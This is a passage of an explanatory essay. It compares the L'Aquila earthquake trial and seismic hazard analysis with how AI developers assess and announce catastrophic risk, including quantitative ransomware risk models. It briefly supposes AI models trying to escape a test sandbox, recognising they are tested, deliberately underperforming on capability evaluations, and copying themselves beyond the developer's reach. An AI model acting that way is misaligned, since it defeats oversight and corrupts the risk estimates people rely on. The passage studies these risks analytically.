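- If they had gone out after the earlier tremors, would they still have been outside at 3:32?

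If a man had always slept in his car after a strong tremor, but told his family after the broadcast that they no longer needed to, his death could meet the test. The death of a neighbour who heard the same broadcast but had never left the house after a tremor could not. Relatives and friends gave evidence about the victims' habits and what had changed them. The court convicted De Bernardinis over 13 of the 29 deaths at issue in the appeal and acquitted him over the other 16.

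The trial judge had based this causal link partly on an anthropologist's theory that official communications shape how people behave. The appeal judges rejected the theory as scientifically untested. They relied instead on the ordinary observation that people tend to believe authorities who appear to have scientific support, and checked it against the evidence for each victim.

On 20 November 2015 Italy's Supreme Court rejected all the appeals against the acquittals, as INGV, the national institute of geophysics and volcanology, records. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). Cavallo (2016), in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*, quotes the court's main principles. Under these principles, scientists must be completely free in their inquiries, and their social responsibility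 begins when their work becomes public. A civil protection body that informs people about a danger must do so transparently, accurately and in language that nobody can misunderstand.

Crispi doubts that De Bernardinis should have been convicted either. He argues that Italian law requires a defendant to have been able to foresee the deaths, not just that people would feel reassured. If nobody could predict the earthquake, neither could De Bernardinis. The appeal court said he could not have ruled out a strong shock, but Crispi objects that many things nobody can rule out are not foreseeable in any useful sense.

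This is a strong legal objection but a weaker account of risk. Residents left their houses because a strong tremor made an earthquake more likely and a night outside was a small inconvenience, not because they had foreseen an earthquake. Even without knowing when one would come, De Bernardinis could have realised that people who gave up this habit would be in more danger if it did.

Domenico Notaro, a legal scholar, makes a broader objection in the roundtable *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017). He thinks criminal law is badly suited to failures that build up across an organisation, because it has to find individuals to blame. But he welcomes the Supreme Court's acceptance in the L'Aquila case that there are limits to what officials can foresee. In an earlier case about the deadly 1998 landslides at Sarno, the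 court had expected officials to plan for the most destructive event that could happen.

L'Aquila supports Notaro's point about organisations. Bertolaso ordered the meeting and gave the false explanation about energy before De Bernardinis repeated it on television, but a court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate case in 2016. The Italian news agency AGI (2016) reported that the court found nothing criminal in his phone call to Stati.

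The families' claims for compensation also had mixed results. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families* reports that in one civil case a court ordered the government to pay after checking whether De Bernardinis's words had influenced each victim. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that in another, judges refused compensation for seven young people because there was no certain evidence that the reassurances had affected them. ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024) reports that the court held the victims themselves at fault.

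### How "we cannot predict it" became "it will not happen"

Jordan and colleagues call a statement that no earthquake will occur in a given place and period an "anti-alarm", and they count both alarms and anti-alarms as predictions. De Bernardinis gave no dates, but residents deciding whether to sleep at home could reasonably take "no danger" to cover the coming nights. That made his statement an anti-alarm, so it needed the same kind of evidence as Giuliani's claim, and neither man had such evidence.

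The experts wanted to discredit Giuliani, and they were right that his method didn't work. But a worthless prediction leaves the probability of an earthquake where it was before. People who had spent weeks worrying about Giuliani's warnings could easily hear "he can't know that an earthquake is coming" as "an earthquake isn't coming". The appeal court reasoned that if anyone had felt reassured by the scientist who gave interviews after the meeting, it was because he had played down Giuliani's prediction, not because he had promised safety.

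The word "improbable" made the confusion worse. It can describe a chance of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, so residents could not tell from it whether the tremors had made an earthquake more likely. The experts said they could not rule out a strong shock, but the interview people saw did not include this qualification.

Nobody made it clear who was speaking for whom. The scientists thought they were advising the Department, while Bertolaso wanted them to speak to the public in its place. Stati told the scientists that she and the mayor had to give political answers, and asked whether the two of them should pay attention to the people spreading alarm. In an interview given before the experts met, De Bernardinis spoke for the "scientific community". He also said that he was speaking as an operational official and not as a scientist, which Crispi counts in his favour, but viewers who saw the interview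 after the meeting could easily have taken it for the experts' conclusion.

Lucy Jones, then a science adviser at the US Geological Survey, thought the appeal court had reached the right result. But she told Physics World that seismologists should not treat it as a vindication, because they also had to take responsibility for how their findings were communicated. Officials in L'Aquila could have given an accurate message without an evacuation order, by saying that a large earthquake remained unlikely, that they could not rule one out, and that people who usually went outside after a strong tremor should keep doing so.

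### The effect on later forecasts

Seismologists outside Italy worried that the case would make experts afraid to speak. Ian Main of the University of Edinburgh, who served with Jordan on the international commission, told Scientific American that the threat of prosecution would discourage honest opinions.

Italy's forecasters had reason for the same worry. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*, Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues (2023) reported that the country's forecasting system was still closed to the public after ten years of operation. The Major Risks Commission received its results in a report every four months, and daily during important earthquake sequences. They wrote that a major obstacle to opening the system was that Italian law did not clearly define the responsibilities of scientists who supplied the forecasts, a problem the L'Aquila trial had made more serious.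 They said discussions about public access were continuing.

The Supreme Court's principle may encourage this caution. If scientists' responsibility begins when their work becomes public, their safest course is to keep it private. But Jordan and colleagues warn that people tend to turn to informal predictions and rumours when official information is lacking, which is how Giuliani found an audience. Keeping the forecasts closed for fear of another trial could therefore recreate some of the conditions that led to the first one.

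### When AI developers assess their own products

AI companies combine the roles that the Italian courts tried to separate. The same company builds a model, assesses its dangers and announces the result.

Suppose a developer rates the risk from its new model as low. In tests inside a restricted computer system, the model rarely tried to get out. The developer also reports that the model often seemed to suspect it was being tested, so the results are a weaker guide to its behavior in real use.

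Such an announcement would be much better than De Bernardinis's interview, because the developer tested the model first and disclosed a reason to doubt the results. But "low", like "improbable", does not by itself give a probability, a period or a level of harm, or show whether the risk has risen since the previous model. People may also remember the rating and forget the doubt about the tests, as viewers in L'Aquila heard "no danger" without the experts' qualification.

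California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to statements of this kind. It covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, and prohibits them from making "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, as quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

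*California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) defines catastrophic risk to include far more than extinction. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

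There is an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. De Bernardinis may well have believed there was no danger, but he would probably have failed a test like this, because it was unreasonable to make the claim before consulting the experts. The scientists would probably have passed, since the appeal court found that they had used the best knowledge available.

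The exception also protects honest forecasts that are followed by a disaster. If a developer carefully estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and one happens, the estimate may still have been sound. Courts that judged it only by the outcome would push developers to call every model dangerous, and people would soon learn little from the warnings.

SB 53 also avoids one of the hardest parts of the L'Aquila case. Because it prohibits the misleading statement itself, the state would not have to show that a particular person relied on the statement and died as a result. However, the penalties are far lighter than a manslaughter conviction. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for a leading AI company.

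A ban on misleading statements could also encourage developers to say less, as liability may have done in Italy. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* thought the penalty would do more harm than good if developers were free to stay silent, but would be worthwhile if the law also made them describe catastrophic risks in enough detail. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential, so the public can't check them against a company's announcements.

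The comparison with L'Aquila is limited because AI developers create the hazard they assess. De Bernardinis's department wanted the public to stay calm, but it had not made the fault and did not earn money from it. An AI developer profits from the model it declares low-risk, so outsiders have more reason to want an independent assessment. The developer can also reduce the hazard, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. It can run more tests when it is unsure, so it is harder to excuse a poor assessment by saying that nobody could have known better.

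People can't protect themselves from AI the way residents of L'Aquila could protect themselves from the earthquake by going outside. Reassurance about AI matters mostly because it may lead regulators, customers and the developer's own staff to relax their precautions. If a developer removes safeguards because it wrongly concludes that a model is safe, it makes a catastrophe more likely, whereas De Bernardinis's words left more people exposed to the earthquake but could not affect whether it happened.

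## Building a hazard curve for earthquakes and for AI

To say more about a new AI model than that its risk is "low", a developer has to estimate how likely each level of harm is over a stated period. Engineers who design dams and nuclear power stations estimate earthquake hazard this way, using probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which the American engineer Allin Cornell introduced in 1968. They consider every earthquake that could shake a site, estimate how often each kind occurs and how strongly the site would shake, and add up the results. They can do this without knowing which earthquake will come next.

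### Sources, rates and sizes

Analysts begin by listing the sources of earthquakes near the site. Suppose the town from the earlier examples has two. Source A is a group of small faults that produces an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more about once a century, a rate of 0.01 a year. Source B is a long fault that has a large earthquake about once every 500 years, a rate of 0.002 a year.

Each source also needs a size distribution. In the 1940s Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter, two seismologists at Caltech, described how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they grow larger:

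log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes a year with magnitude M or greater. *a* reflects how active the area is, and *b* is how quickly N falls as magnitude rises. In most places *b* is close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude. If source A has *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, it produces 0.01 earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more, 0.001 of magnitude 6 or more and 0.0001 of magnitude 7 or more. Of the earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, 90% are below magnitude 6, 9% are between 6 and 7, and 1% are larger.

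Analysts apply the Gutenberg-Richter law only between a minimum and a maximum magnitude. The minimum leaves out earthquakes too small to damage anything, and the maximum is needed because a rupture can't be longer than the faults it breaks. Some seismologists think that certain faults mostly produce earthquakes of one typical size, as Bakun and Lindh assumed at Parkfield. Source B is a fault of this kind.

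### Shaking at the site

Shaking usually weakens with distance, an effect seismologists call attenuation. They use recordings of past earthquakes to estimate the median shaking for a given magnitude, distance and type of ground, and how widely shaking varies around that median.

Suppose earthquakes between magnitude 5 and 6 on source A shake the town at a median of 0.11 g, with a standard deviation of 0.65 in the natural logarithm of the shaking. On that logarithmic scale, 0.17 g is ln(0.17/0.11) / 0.65 = 0.67 standard deviations above the median. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, about 25% of these earthquakes will shake the town at more than 0.17 g.

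Larger earthquakes are more likely to exceed 0.17 g. If the chance is 73% between magnitudes 6 and 7 and 93% above that, the average for source A is:

(0.90 × 0.25) + (0.09 × 0.73) + (0.01 × 0.93) = 0.30

Three quarters of this 30% comes from the group of smallest earthquakes, because they are much more common. For source B, suppose the chance of exceeding 0.17 g is 60%.

### Adding up the rates

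The town's total rate of shaking above 0.17 g is the sum of the two sources:

(0.01 × 0.30) + (0.002 × 0.60) = 0.003 + 0.0012 = 0.0042 a year

That is about one event every 238 years. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.0042 × 50), or 19%. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives the points of a hazard curve:

| Shaking above | Chance per earthquake, source A | Chance per earthquake, source B | Total rate a year | Chance in 50 years |
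|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 g | 83% | 96% | 0.0102 | 40% |
| 0.17 g | 30% | 60% | 0.0042 | 19% |
| 0.25 g | 13% | 40% | 0.0021 | 10% |
| 0.50 g | 2% | 10% | 0.0004 | 2% |

Source B accounts for a sixth of the earthquakes but half of the hazard at 0.5 g. It therefore matters more to an engineer designing a hospital than to someone insuring against cracked plaster.

Cornell's formula performs the same calculation for every possible magnitude and distance. In its modern form it is:

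λ(x) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∬ P(X > x | m, r) fᵢ(m) gᵢ(r) dm dr

- λ(x) is the yearly rate at which shaking at the site exceeds the level x.
- Σᵢ means adding up the results for all the sources, where *i* is the number of the source.
- νᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquakes on source *i* above the minimum magnitude.
- P(X > x | m, r) is the chance that the shaking X exceeds x in an earthquake of magnitude *m* at distance *r*.
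- fᵢ(m) and gᵢ(r) describe how common each magnitude and each distance is among the earthquakes of source *i*.
- The double integral, ∬ … dm dr, averages the chance of exceeding x over all those magnitudes and distances.

For source A and 0.17 g, νᵢ is 0.01 and the double integral equals 0.30. Experts often disagree about the inputs, so analysts usually repeat the calculation with rival models and weight the results, using a logic tree.

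### Translating the steps to AI

An AI hazard curve could have the same parts. The fault would correspond to a threat scenario, such as criminals using AI to carry out ransomware attacks, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. Earthquakes would correspond to attempted attacks or, in scenarios without an attacker, to failures of an AI system. Attenuation would correspond to the target's defences, since a well-protected company suffers less from the same attack. Money lost or people killed would replace ground acceleration. The curve might show the chance that at least one AI-assisted attack next year causes more than $1 million, $100 million or $10 billion in damage.

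Unlike an earthquake hazard curve, an AI curve measured in money or deaths would combine hazard and risk, because those losses depend on who is exposed. Attempts and defences are also not independent, because attackers can look for the weakest target, whereas how often a fault produces earthquakes doesn't depend on how well nearby houses are built.

AI researchers took this approach mainly from nuclear engineering, not seismology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) does the same for AI. It calculates risk by multiplying how often a sequence of events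 begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm it then causes. The first two terms correspond to the rate of earthquakes and the probability that shaking exceeds a given level in probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA).

### A ransomware model, step by step

Murray and Barrett's group tested the six-step method on cyberattacks in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

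The modellers first combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives about 560 possible scenarios for cyberattacks. They then drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists breaking into a well-guarded defence company, and favour those that have been common in the past or that AI might change. The companion study ended up with nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs who redirect company invoices to a leading state's spies.

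In the second step, the modellers break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They then divide an attempt into stages. If an attacker must complete every stage, they multiply the probabilities. If either of two independent routes would be enough, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂). Smaller stages are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI, but dividing an attack too finely makes it easier to leave out a route that an expert would have considered unprompted.

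The third step is to set a baseline for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. In one of the nine scenarios, gangs of about ten criminals steal and encrypt the files of companies with 75 to 250 employees. The modellers started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. They estimated that about 200 were gangs of this kind, and that 40% of these attacked companies of this size. Of those, they estimated that 40% both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the gangs doing both broke in through a software flaw. That left about ten gangs, each making around 200 attempts a year.

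For each attempt, they put the chance of breaking in at 60%, of running malicious software at 50%, of gaining an administrator's powers at 70%, of spreading to other computers at 65% and of encrypting the data at 80%. After they included several easier stages, the chance of completing the whole attack was 6.4%. A successful attack cost the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since only about 30% of victims paid. The expected loss was therefore:

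10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

This is the PSHA calculation for a single source, with an extra term for damage. The gangs make 2,000 attempts a year, and 128 of them succeed.

The inputs are very uncertain. The modellers estimated that there were 1 to 40 gangs, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, which gives a total of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year. As a check, they scaled up the gangs' ransom income to all ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. However, this checks only the ransom payments, and recovery costs make up about 80% of the loss.

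The method also relies on experts to review the baseline. In one trial, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests the reviewer read the figures carefully, but it does little to show whether the other nine were right.

The fourth step is to choose measurements of AI capability that can be linked to the model. The cyber study used two sets of test tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

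In the fifth step, experts estimate how much AI changes each number in the baseline. They suppose that a particular task is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, and estimate, for instance, how likely a gang with full access to that AI would be to break into a company. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

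Finally, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times across all the experts. The results form a distribution of expected yearly losses.

That distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average loss (epistemic uncertainty), but not how much losses would vary from year to year by chance (aleatory uncertainty). To build a hazard curve, the modellers would also need to know how often single attacks cause extreme damage. For example, if one successful attack in 1,000 cost more than $10 million, such attacks would occur at a rate of 0.128 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year would be 12%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer such figures, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

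### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was for amateur invoice fraud, because AI can write personalised emails and research their recipients. Losses rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve all the test tasks in the model. AI has improved so much since October 2025 that the hypothetical case is probably now the better guide.

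None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. AI sometimes led to more attacks and sometimes made each one more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state. One explanation was that AI could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the method, because the estimates for AI-assisted attacks had narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered their average. These two results are therefore poor evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

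Most of the estimates came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, they covered only ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other scenarios, the team asked the model to answer as five different kinds of security expert.

The team could compare the AI's estimates with the human experts' on the ransomware scenario. On average, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the experts' increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the AI's. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, unless the human experts were wrong. Human judgement had problems too. One expert gave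 a value for AI-assisted attacks that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it.

The experts' reasons are more useful than the totals. They disagreed, for instance, about whether AI would create many new gangs. AI can supply technical skill, but a criminal who wants to rent ransomware also needs a reputation, and one supplier, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Researchers could investigate which of these obstacles matters more. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

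### Bands and networks

When there are few data, a figure such as 6.4% can look more certain than it is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, therefore place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. They recommend this especially for new or rare events that have no useful historical record. As Murray and colleagues summarise the method, it has severity levels from marginal to globally catastrophic, and assessors can estimate the likelihood of a misuse scenario by multiplying three probabilities:

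P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Bands show the uncertainty but do not remove it. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% to 100% chance that the capability exists, a 1% to 10% chance that someone would then misuse it and a 0.1% to 1% chance that the misuse would cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a probability of catastrophe between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Each estimate spans a factor of 10, but the result spans a factor of 1,000. A band that wide may still help a developer to rank dangers, but it can't show whether a safeguard has halved the probability of one of them.

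Bayesian networks combine estimates and revise them as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes them as an alternative to the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies. Most of those thresholds are yes-or-no tests of capability, often with vague terms such as "meaningful" help to an attacker. A few contain numbers, such as the AI company Magic's, which include a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws. But the thresholds generally lack probabilities so, like earthquake alarms, they can't distinguish a model just over the line from one far beyond it.

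A Bayesian network consists of variables, called nodes, and arrows that show which variables affect which others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI can write working attack software. An attacker who uses the AI must break into a company and then spread through its computer network. If the AI has the ability, each stage has a 90% chance of success. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. In the Bayesian network, arrows run from the AI's ability to both stages.

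Considered separately, each stage has a 26% chance of success. Multiplying 26% by 26% gives 6.8%, but that is the wrong answer. Both stages depend on the same ability, so the chance that both succeed is:

(0.20 × 0.90 × 0.90) + (0.80 × 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.17

The correct figure, 17%, is two and a half times as high. The probability then rises to 81% if a test establishes that the AI has the ability, and falls to 1% if the test rules it out.

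Jackson and colleagues also suggest combining expert opinion with later data by treating the opinion as a certain number of past cases, so that it has less influence on the estimate as real cases accumulate. Suppose an expert gives a kind of attack a 10% chance of success, and the modellers count this opinion as 20 cases, two of them successes. If four of the next ten real attempts succeed, the total becomes six successes in 30 cases, and the estimate rises to 20%.

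Building a Bayesian network can require somebody to supply many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five other yes-or-no variables needs 32, one for each combination of their values. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to start with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions. The cyber study's models are also Bayesian networks, but the modellers simplified them so that each stage of an attack depends only on the previous stage and the AI's test score.

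### Scenarios missing from the list

The sum in Cornell's formula includes only the sources that analysts have thought of, and seismologists know that their lists are incomplete. The 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles, for instance, struck on a fault that nobody had mapped. To allow for earthquakes away from known faults, seismologists add background sources and estimate their rates from the small earthquakes recorded in each area.

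AI modellers have no comparable record. Jackson and colleagues argue that nuclear engineers can specify and limit the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI. Wisakanto's group compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. An AI may find a way to cause harm that its assessors never considered.

Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for causes the modellers have left out. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They say their scenarios favour familiar kinds of attack and could miss, for example, an AI agent that uses a self-spreading program against driverless cars. They argue that such novel attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is reasonable for average losses from cybercrime, but less reasonable for catastrophes, which may be more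 likely to come from something new.

A method that starts from a baseline also works poorly for new kinds of attack. If amateur hackers currently make no attempts to sabotage uranium plants, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor for AI's effect still gives zero. The modellers would have to estimate the new rate directly.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to make the list of scenarios more complete by working through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible harms forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. This should uncover scenarios that a list of familiar attacks would miss, but it can't show how many remain undiscovered.

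If the estimates for the listed scenarios are right, their total is a lower bound, since adding a missing source can only raise it. But errors in those estimates can make the total too high or too low. The cyber study's estimates are higher because it assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and left out new defences that companies might adopt in response. Adding up the scenarios could also count some harm twice, because one covers criminals who sell stolen passwords and another covers criminals who buy them.

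Modellers could at least estimate how much their list of scenarios misses. If they published the list in advance and three of the next 20 serious incidents fitted none of its scenarios, the list would appear to cover about 85% of such incidents. It might cover a smaller share of catastrophes.

### Failures that happen together

The 17% in the network example was higher than the 6.8% because two stages of an attack had a common cause. The cyber study deals with part of this problem by linking each stage to the AI's test scores. It does not account for a higher chance of success attracting more attackers, although Murray and colleagues expect that it would. When the chance of success and the number of attackers rise together, multiplying their separate averages gives too low a result.

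A common cause can also affect every scenario at once, because all the estimates rely on tests of what the AI can do. If the testers did not bring out the AI's full abilities, or if the AI deliberately performed badly, the estimates for fraud, ransomware and sabotage could all be too low. Adding more scenarios would not help, because they would rely on the same tests. Murray and colleagues expect that this source of error would outweigh every other uncertainty in the risk models.

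The widest common cause is the AI model itself. An earthquake damages one region, but a flaw in an AI model can affect thousands of organisations around the world that use copies of it. Ordinary software already has this problem. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI agent that has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any given year. On average there will be one failure a year, whether or not the failures are linked. The pattern of failures, however, could be completely different:

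| | Failures are independent | One shared flaw causes every failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in a year | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding up rates, as Cornell's formula does, gives the correct average whether the failures are independent or share a flaw. But an analyst who then uses 1 − exp(−rate × time) is assuming that they are independent. If they share a flaw, this would greatly overstate the chance of at least one failure and understate the chance of a disaster. A hazard curve for AI should therefore treat a flaw in a widely used model as one large event, just as seismologists count an earthquake that damages 1,000 houses as one earthquake.

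Independent failures also give more warning. If the 1,000 agents fail separately, the companies will probably see one fail within a year or two, but if the agents share a flaw, ten years without a failure would be normal.

### A scale for loss of control

A hazard curve needs a scale of severity on its horizontal axis. Cyberattacks can be measured in money and biological attacks in deaths, but there is no agreed scale for people losing control of an AI system.

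Murray and colleagues think their method should work for loss of control, because these scenarios also involve an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The first two conditions seem reasonable, since an AI system can take the place of the criminal and researchers can divide an escape into steps. The third is doubtful. An AI might copy itself to computers its developer can't reach and then do nothing for a month. Nobody would die and little money would be lost, but most safety researchers would consider this more serious than a malfunction that costs $10 million before an operator switches the system off. Even California's SB 53 counts an escape from a developer's control as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to mass casualties or very large financial losses.

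Earthquake research offers a partial solution. Seismologists ranked shaking by its effects before they had good instruments, and they still use the Modified Mercalli scale, which runs from I, for shaking that hardly anyone feels, to XII, for total destruction. AI researchers could rank incidents by how hard it is to regain control. At the lowest level, an operator could stop the system immediately. Higher up, stopping it might take days or require other organisations to shut down their own computers, and at the top level nobody could stop it.

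A ranking like this would be enough for a hazard curve, which needs only an order of severity and the chance of exceeding each level. Calculating an expected loss would require more, because the ranking doesn't establish how many incidents at the second level are as bad as one at the fourth. The researchers would also need a new way to measure rates, since the world before AI provides no baseline. They could count incidents per million hours of operation, which should work for the lower levels if developers report incidents honestly, but there would be none to count at the highest level.

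## How earthquake probabilities are updated day by day

The town's hazard curve assumes that earthquakes occur at a constant rate. That is good enough for designing a building to stand for 50 years, but it doesn't help a resident decide where to sleep after a strong tremor. Operational earthquake forecasting (OEF), in which official bodies keep revising the probabilities, is meant to help with such decisions.

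### The commission's recommendations

The international commission that Italy set up after the L'Aquila earthquake gave OEF its present form. Guido Bertolaso, who had ordered the "media move" to calm residents, appointed the commission's ten members, who came from nine countries.

Jordan and colleagues' commission recommended that Italy's Civil Protection Department publish earthquake probabilities continuously, including in quiet periods, when they are low. People who had watched the figures rise and fall for years would understand them better in a crisis. The commission also wanted an independent panel of experts to evaluate the forecasts and report directly to the head of the Department. Scientists would estimate the hazard but leave decisions about how to respond to the authorities.

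Before a forecasting model came into official use, its developers would have to show that it outperformed a constant-rate forecast on past earthquakes. While the model was in use, testing would continue on earthquakes that occurred after each forecast.

The commission surveyed China, Greece, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States and found that none had a regularly updated national system for short-term forecasting. It was cautious about the benefits of such forecasts because nobody had convincingly shown that they saved lives or money beyond what long-term hazard maps already did. Strict building codes and strengthening old buildings were still the most effective protection.

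### Renewal and clustering

Seismologists have two main kinds of model for how earthquake probabilities change over time. Renewal models, like the Parkfield forecast, base the probability of another earthquake on the time since the fault's last one. The probability is very low at first and grows as the years pass.

Source B, the long fault near the town, has a large earthquake about once every 500 years. Suppose the gaps between its earthquakes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 150 years, and F(x) is the share of gaps that end within x years. If the last earthquake was 100 years ago, the chance of another in the next 50 years is:

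[F(150) − F(100)] / [1 − F(100)] = 0.6%

The division is necessary because the gap has already lasted 100 years. If the last earthquake was 500 years ago, the same calculation gives 26%. A constant rate would give 9.5% in both cases.

On real faults the effect is usually smaller. The Coachella section of the San Andreas fault last ruptured in about 1680. Under a renewal model in California's official forecast, a large earthquake there was 1.7 times as likely over 30 years as under a constant rate.

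The evidence for renewal models is also limited. Few faults have a long enough record to test them, and some of the longer records, from Lebanon and China, don't show a single regular interval. Researchers tested the related idea that the next large earthquakes will fill "gaps" where faults have been quiet for a long time, and it failed around the Pacific. In Italy, early versions of renewal models did not significantly improve on constant rates.

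In a clustering model, the probability of further earthquakes jumps after each earthquake and then decays. When a fault slips, it changes the stress on the faults around it, pushing some closer to failure and clamping others. These changes are typically no more than a few bars, while an earthquake releases tens or hundreds of bars, so they probably bring forward earthquakes on faults that were already close to failure.

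Most daily forecasts rely on statistics about how earlier earthquake sequences developed. Forecasters could in principle use physical models instead, calculating stress changes to work out which faults are now more dangerous. They mostly don't, because these models did worse than purely statistical ones over short periods in tests on past earthquakes, and because one global study found that only 61% of triggered earthquakes occurred where the calculated stress had risen.

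The two kinds of model differ most on the day after a large earthquake, when a renewal model gives its lowest probability and a clustering model gives its highest. Both could be partly right, because the fault that just broke may take centuries to build up strain again, while neighbouring faults are under more stress than before. But the clustering models that the commission reviewed mostly left out the positions of known faults. Edward Field of USGS and his colleagues combined the two approaches in a model for California in 2017.

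### Omori's law and the ETAS model

In 1894 the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori observed that the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake. If there are 100 aftershocks a day one day after it, there will be about ten a day after ten days and one a day after 100 days. The modern version of Omori's law is:

n(t) = K / (t + c)^p

Here *n*(*t*) is the number of aftershocks per day, *t* days after the main earthquake. *K* is larger for sequences that produce more aftershocks, and *p*, usually close to 1, sets how quickly the rate falls. The constant *c*, a small fraction of a day, keeps the rate finite when *t* is zero.

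Omori's law treats one main earthquake as the cause of the whole sequence. In 1988 the statistician Yosihiko Ogata proposed the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake can trigger others, and those can trigger more. The rate at any moment is:

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ K × 10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

- λ(t) is the expected number of earthquakes per day at time *t*, counting only those of at least magnitude M₀, the smallest in the model.
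- μ is the background rate of earthquakes that no earlier earthquake triggered.
- Σᵢ means adding up the contributions of all the earthquakes so far, where *i* is the number of the earthquake.
- K sets how many others an earthquake of magnitude M₀ triggers.
- 10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) increases that number for larger earthquakes. If α is 1, a magnitude 6 earthquake triggers ten times as many as a magnitude 5.
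- (t − tᵢ + c)^p is the decay from Omori's law, measured from the time tᵢ at which earthquake *i* occurred.

Forecasters then use the Gutenberg-Richter law to split the total by magnitude. To draw a map, they also multiply each earthquake's contribution by a factor that decreases with distance from that earthquake.

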